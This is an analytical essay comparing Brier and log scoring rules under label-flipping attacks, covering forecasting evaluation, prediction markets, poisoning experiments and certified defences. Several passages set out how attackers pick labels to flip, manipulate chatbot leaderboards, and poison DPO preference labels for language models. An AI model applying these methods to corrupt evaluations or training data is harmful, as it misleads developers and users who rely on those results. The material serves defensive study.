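Under the log rule, flipping a label adds the log-odds of *p* to the loss. For any smooth proper rule with a symmetric weight function, the added loss is the area under that function between one half and *p*, so it has an upper limit exactly when the rule is bounded.

| Probability given to what happened | Brier cost of a flip | Log cost of a flip |
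|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | −0.2 | −0.41 |
| 0.9 | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| 0.99 | 0.98 | 4.6 |
| 0.999 | 0.998 | 6.9 |
| 0.999999 | 1.00 | 13.8 |

Under both rules, an attacker does the most damage by flipping the answers to questions that the forecaster got right with high confidence. Raising that confidence from 0.9 to 0.999999 multiplies the damage from a flip by six under the log score, but only by 1.25 under Brier. The negative values in the first row show that an attacker can also help a forecaster by flipping answers that the forecaster got wrong.

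If an attacker flips 1% of the answers, all on forecasts of 0.999, the average loss rises by 0.010 under Brier and 0.069 under log. Whether that matters depends on how far apart the competitors' scores are under the same rule. In Turtel and colleagues' comparison of five training rewards, the best and worst models differed by 0.0083 in Brier score and 0.041 in log loss. The increase from the attack is 1.2 times that gap under Brier and 1.7 times under log.

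That comparison assumes the flips hurt only one competitor. When everyone answers the same questions, a flip affects the ranking through the difference in how much each competitor's score drops. If the target said 0.999 and a rival said 0.95, flipping 1% of the labels moves the gap between them by 0.040 under log and only 0.001 under Brier.

An attacker who knows that the evaluator uses Brier would instead target the question on which the two forecasts differ most, because a flip changes the forecasters' relative scores by twice that difference. Suppose the event happened, and the target said 0.8 while the rival said 0.4. Flipping the label worsens the target's total score relative to the rival's by 0.8, eight times as much as a flip on the near-certain question.

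On the 965 questions in Turtel and colleagues' test, the log-trained model led the Brier-trained one by 0.006 in log loss. Two flipped labels on questions like the near-certain one would reverse that lead. The Brier-trained model led by 0.0005 in Brier score, and one flipped label on a question like the disputed one would reverse that. The log-trained model's lead over the untrained model was much larger, and reversing it would take 12 flips under log and 26 under Brier. Brier therefore offers little protection unless the lead is large.

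Public chatbot leaderboards show how far manipulation can move a ranking. Visitors vote on which of two anonymous chatbots gave the better answer, and the Bradley–Terry model, usually fitted by minimizing log loss, uses the votes to estimate each chatbot's strength. *Leaderboard Hacking* (2026) tests three attacks: casting strategic votes, choosing prompts that suit one chatbot, and entering irrelevant chatbots. Each attack can raise a chatbot by up to 15 to 20 places, and together they can raise one by up to 45. In *A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation*, Oyarhoseini, Lin and Karimi (2026) estimate how much each vote influences the ranking. By using those estimates to choose which votes to drop, add or flip, they could promote or demote a chosen chatbot with fewer changes than earlier methods needed. Neither paper compares scoring rules, and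 preference votes have no true answer to check against, so the effects may differ in size in forecasting.

### Falsified and disputed outcomes on prediction markets

The edited map of Myrnohrad and the temperature spike at the Paris airport both concerned questions people had bet money on. If the market price of "yes" is *m*, each dollar staked on "yes" earns a profit of (1 − *m*)/*m* when the outcome is recorded as "yes". The logarithm of that profit is exactly the log flip cost for a forecaster who agreed with the market, so an honest forecaster loses the most under the log score on the bets that are most profitable to corrupt.

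A recorded outcome can also be doubtful without any tampering. *Polymarket's $345 million Iran peace bet is stuck because nobody can agree* (Dina, 2026) describes a market on a peace deal with Iran. The contract required a "permanent" peace, and traders disputed whether an interim agreement counted. Polymarket sends disputes to UMA, where holders of a cryptocurrency token vote on the answer and larger holders have more votes. Someone who has bet on the outcome may therefore also help decide it. A forecaster who correctly gave a lasting peace a probability of 0.03 would take a log loss of 3.5 and a Brier loss of 0.94 if the vote went to "yes".

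A random re-check gives a poor estimate of this risk because a few valuable questions may account for nearly all of it. A better method is to list the vulnerable questions before they resolve, then re-check all of them. Examples are questions with large sums at stake, a single data source or a contestable word in the contract. Making the list in advance avoids the bias that comes from re-checking only the surprising answers.

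### What a bounded loss guarantees in training

Statisticians study attacks on training data with a contamination model. In Peter Huber's version, described in *Computationally Efficient and Statistically Optimal Robust High-Dimensional Linear Regression* (2023), a share 1 − ε of the data comes from the distribution of interest and a share ε comes from any distribution. *Robust Learning with Optimal Error* (Blanc, 2026) also considers a stronger attacker, who sees the whole clean dataset before choosing which share ε to replace, and a more limited one, who can change only the labels.

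A bounded loss limits the harm an attacker can do by changing only labels. If flipping one label changes the loss on that example by at most *C*, then flipping a share ε of the labels changes any model's average loss by at most *C*ε. The model with the lowest loss on the recorded labels may look better than it is by up to *C*ε, and the truly best model may look worse than it is by up to *C*ε. The chosen model's average loss on the true labels is therefore at most 2*C*ε above the lowest achievable.

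For Brier, *C* is 1, so flipping 1% of the labels can add at most 0.02. For log loss clipped at 0.001, *C* is 6.9 and the limit is 0.14, while unclipped log loss has no limit. Im and Grigas (2023), in *Binary Classification with Instance and Label Dependent Label Noise*, prove a similar result that also covers new data. Their limit is 3*C*ρ plus a term that shrinks as the sample grows, where the two error rates ε₀ and ε₁ sum to at most ρ for every input.

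These guarantees cover only the average loss, so a model can meet them and still fail completely on a small class. If 1% of patients have a disease and a model gives each of those patients a zero probability of having it, the average Brier loss rises by at most 0.01, which is within the limit of 0.02.

Boundedness matters more when the attacker can also invent inputs. In logistic regression with log loss, an example's influence on the fit grows in proportion to the size of its input, so one extremely large input with a wrong label can dominate. With the Brier score, the loss on that example can never exceed 1, and its influence fades as the model becomes more confident that the label is wrong.

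Some damage is unavoidable under any loss. Suppose one kind of input makes up 10% of the data and its true label is always the same, but unknown. An attacker who flips half of those labels, 5% of the whole dataset, leaves them split evenly between "yes" and "no". A classifier that always gives the same answer for these inputs may be wrong on the full 10%, while one that tosses a coin is wrong on 5% on average. Bshouty, Eiron and Kushilevitz showed in 2002 that when an attacker can corrupt a fraction ε of the labels, the general limit on error is 2ε for classifiers that always give the same answer to the same input. Blanc proves that the limit is ε for randomised classifiers and gives an algorithm that approaches it. Both log and Brier scores lead to a forecast of 0.5 in the example, which expresses the same uncertainty as the coin toss.

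### When most labels in one region are wrong

If an attacker flips most of the labels for one kind of input, changing the loss cannot repair the damage. For example, a group of loan applicants might make up 2% of the data and repay 90% of the time. If an attacker flips 80% of the group's labels, the error rate of the whole dataset rises by only 1.6 percentage points, but the group's recorded repayment rate falls to 26%. A flexible model trained with any strictly proper loss will then forecast 26% for the group, and one trained with the absolute loss will forecast 0%. Correcting for the average error rate of 1.6% changes the 26% to 25%, slightly further from the true rate.

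*Label Noise: Ignorance Is Bliss* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) proves that no learning method can escape this using the recorded labels alone. It compares how strongly the recorded and true labels favour the right class at each input. Where the two favour different classes, the recorded labels carry no usable signal. For yes/no questions, any method's worst-case increase in error rate is at least half the share of such inputs. Minimising mistakes on the recorded labels, as if they were all correct, has a worst-case increase of no more than the full share, plus sampling error. A better loss could therefore at best halve the part of the worst case that doesn't come from sampling error.

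Outside information can still help. Zhu and colleagues fitted a linear classifier to features that a network had learned without labels, and got the best results at the time on photographs with human label errors. An attacker who can change only labels cannot affect those features. But the classifier itself learns from the labels, so it would still misclassify the loan applicants.

### Label-flipping experiments

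Flipping labels indiscriminately does little harm to some models. *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* (2026) flipped up to 20% of the labels on MNIST. At 20%, logistic regression lost 7.1 percentage points of accuracy. A random forest, which averages many decision trees, never lost more than 0.75 points.

A targeted attack needs far fewer label flips. *On Robustness of Linear Classifiers to Targeted Data Poisoning* (2025) searches for the smallest number of label changes that would make a classifier give the answer an attacker wants on one chosen test case. In one example with handwritten digits, relabelling two training images as "4" was enough to make the classifier output "4" for the chosen image. A loan applicant could use the same approach to get a single application approved.

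In *Poisoned Acoustics*, Dahme (2025) corrupted labels to make a model misclassify a whole class. A small neural network learned to identify vehicles from about 9,600 sound recordings, of which 84% were cars and 2.7% were trucks. Relabelling 48 trucks as cars, 0.5% of the data, made the network classify 95.7% of test trucks as cars. Overall accuracy stayed at 87.6%. Misclassifying every truck could have lowered it by at most 2.7 points, so a team that monitored only overall accuracy would not have noticed the attack.

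The result needs some caution because the strongest version of the attack supposedly relabelled 192 trucks, but the training data contained only about 182. The 48 flips changed about a quarter of the truck labels, so a flexible model with plenty of data would still have classified most trucks correctly, provided they sound different from cars. The network used log loss, and Dahme tested no other loss. Measuring accuracy separately for each class would have exposed this attack under any loss, provided the test labels were clean.

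Attackers can also flip the preference labels that developers use to train language models. In direct preference optimization (DPO), a person or program marks the better of two answers, and training applies log loss to the model's implied probability that the marked answer is better. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) found that standard DPO was among the methods most sensitive to flipped preferences, and that versions designed for noisy labels were more robust. The flips in that study depended on features of the answers, such as length, rather than on an attacker's choices.

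Under log loss, flipping a label changes the gradient on the logit by exactly 1, whatever probability *p* the model predicts. Under Brier, the change is 2*p*(1 − *p*), which is never more than one half and is close to zero when *p* is near 0 or 1. Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks*, base a defence on the constant change under log loss. In a simplified model with fixed features, the damage a flip could do depends only on how much the two answers in a pair differ, so it can be calculated for every pair before training. If an attacker can flip at most *K* pairs, the defence removes the *K* pairs with the largest potential damage, without guessing which ones the attacker changed.

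After trimming, the attack can shift the average gradient by at most *K* times the largest remaining potential damage, divided by the number of pairs left. Trimming also introduces a bias, even if nobody attacked, because the removed pairs were also the most distinctive. A softer version gives those pairs less weight instead of removing them. In tests on three preference datasets, removal helped most when the flipped labels were on high-impact pairs.

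### Certified defences

A certified defence comes with a proof that a given prediction would stay the same after any attack up to a certain size. One common design splits the training data into separate parts, trains a model on each, and combines their predictions by vote. A flipped label affects only one part, so it can change at most one vote. If 61 models out of 101 predict one class and 40 predict another, flipping any ten labels cannot change the result.

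That calculation assumes that one flip is always enough to change a model's vote. *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues, 2026) instead calculates how many flips each model needs. On CIFAR-10, ten parts with this information could withstand up to 26.5% more flips, for the median test image, than 1,000 parts without it. The main results are for idealised, infinitely wide networks trained with a squared loss on raw scores. Such a network's output is a weighted sum of the training labels, which makes the effect of each flip easy to calculate, a minor practical advantage of squared loss over log loss.

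*A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences* (2026) covers attackers who change both images and labels. Its defence adds random noise to the training data, and in some versions flips a share of the labels at random, so that no single label has much influence. On the easy task of telling handwritten 1s from 7s, it certified some predictions against corruption of up to 3.5% of the training data, while an earlier method certified essentially none beyond 0.5%. These certificates guarantee only that the predicted class stays the same. An attacker could still move the probability of the right class from 0.99 to 0.6, so a user who needs probabilities gets much less protection.

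### Discarding the truth along with the attack

A defence that drops examples with surprising labels will also drop correct records of rare events. Suppose an insurer has 10,000 policies, each with a 0.5% chance of a claim, and about 50 lead to one. If the insurer guards against tampering by dropping the 1% of examples with the highest loss, it removes all the claims, and the best forecast for the remaining data is zero. With the Brier loss on all the examples, the best forecast is still 0.5%, although a limited model may fit the rare claims poorly.

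The same conflict arises in research on small groups. *Improving group robustness under noisy labels using predictive uncertainty* (2022) explains that methods for noisy labels treat low-loss examples as probably correct, while methods for protecting small groups look for high-loss examples. *Label Noise Robustness for Domain-Agnostic Fair Corrections via Nearest Neighbors Label Spreading* (2024) tried to combine the two. It used the errors of a model trained with a noise-robust loss to find minority examples, which a second stage would then give more weight. The model did get minority examples wrong, but it also disagreed with the labels of mislabelled majority examples, and these increasingly outnumbered the minority examples as the label error rate rose. Accuracy for the worst-served group then fell sharply.

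*Quantifying and mitigating the impact of label errors on model disparity metrics* (2023) measured calibration separately for a majority and for a minority with 30% of the data. With noise-aware training, including a robust loss, the majority's calibration held up until about a quarter of the labels were wrong, but the minority's worsened even at low error rates. A defence can therefore look successful on average while failing the group with the least data, which is also the group an attacker can target by changing the fewest labels.

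### Chosen outcomes that the record gets right

Another body of theory also assumes an adversary, but one who chooses the outcomes, which the forecaster then sees correctly. Its guarantees therefore don't protect against false labels. In *U-Calibration*, Kleinberg, Paes Leme and colleagues (2023) consider a forecaster who states a chance of rain each day for *T* days, knowing only the past. The forecaster's regret is the total loss minus the loss from stating the overall frequency of rain every day. U-calibration error is the largest regret under any bounded proper rule.

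Low regret under Brier does not guarantee low regret under the other rules. Kleinberg and colleagues give a randomised method whose expected U-calibration error grows only in proportion to √*T*, so the average per day shrinks towards zero whatever the weather does. Anyone who acts on the forecasts and has limited possible gains and losses is in effect scoring them with some bounded proper rule, so the method works for all such people at once and needs no information about what they want.

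Foster and Hart (2025) prove in *Proper Calibeating* that a forecaster who is calibrated by the Brier measure is calibrated under every bounded proper rule. If the average squared gap between forecasts and frequencies is *k*, the corresponding average under another rule is at most *M*√*k*, where *M* limits how much that rule's losses can change with the forecast. The log score has no finite *M*. A forecaster who gives probability 0 to events that happen once in a thousand times has a squared gap of 0.000001 but an infinite log loss. Multiplying a rule by 1,000 multiplies all its scores by 1,000, so limiting *M* also puts the rules on a common scale.

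A related goal, calibeating, means scoring at least as well as another forecaster would after perfect recalibration. It does not carry over so easily. Foster and Hart construct a ten-day example in which one forecaster achieves this under Brier but not under the spherical score, even though both are perfectly calibrated.

These general results rely on boundedness, but the log score can also have strong guarantees. In *Calibeating Made Simple* (2026), the error grows with √*T* for general bounded rules but only with the logarithm of *T* for log and Brier. *Calibeating for General Proper Losses* (Fichtl, Guzmán and Mehta, 2026) gives a single algorithm that achieves logarithmic regret for a family of rules that includes log and Brier.

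If someone falsifies the record, all these methods learn from the false outcomes. Each falsified day can change both the forecaster's loss and the constant forecast's loss by up to *C*. If a fraction ε of *T* days is falsified, regret on the true outcomes can therefore exceed regret on the recorded ones by up to 2*C*ε*T*. Under Brier, with 1% of 10,000 days falsified, the gap can reach 200, or 0.02 per day. Collecting more days does not reduce the gap per day if the same fraction is falsified.
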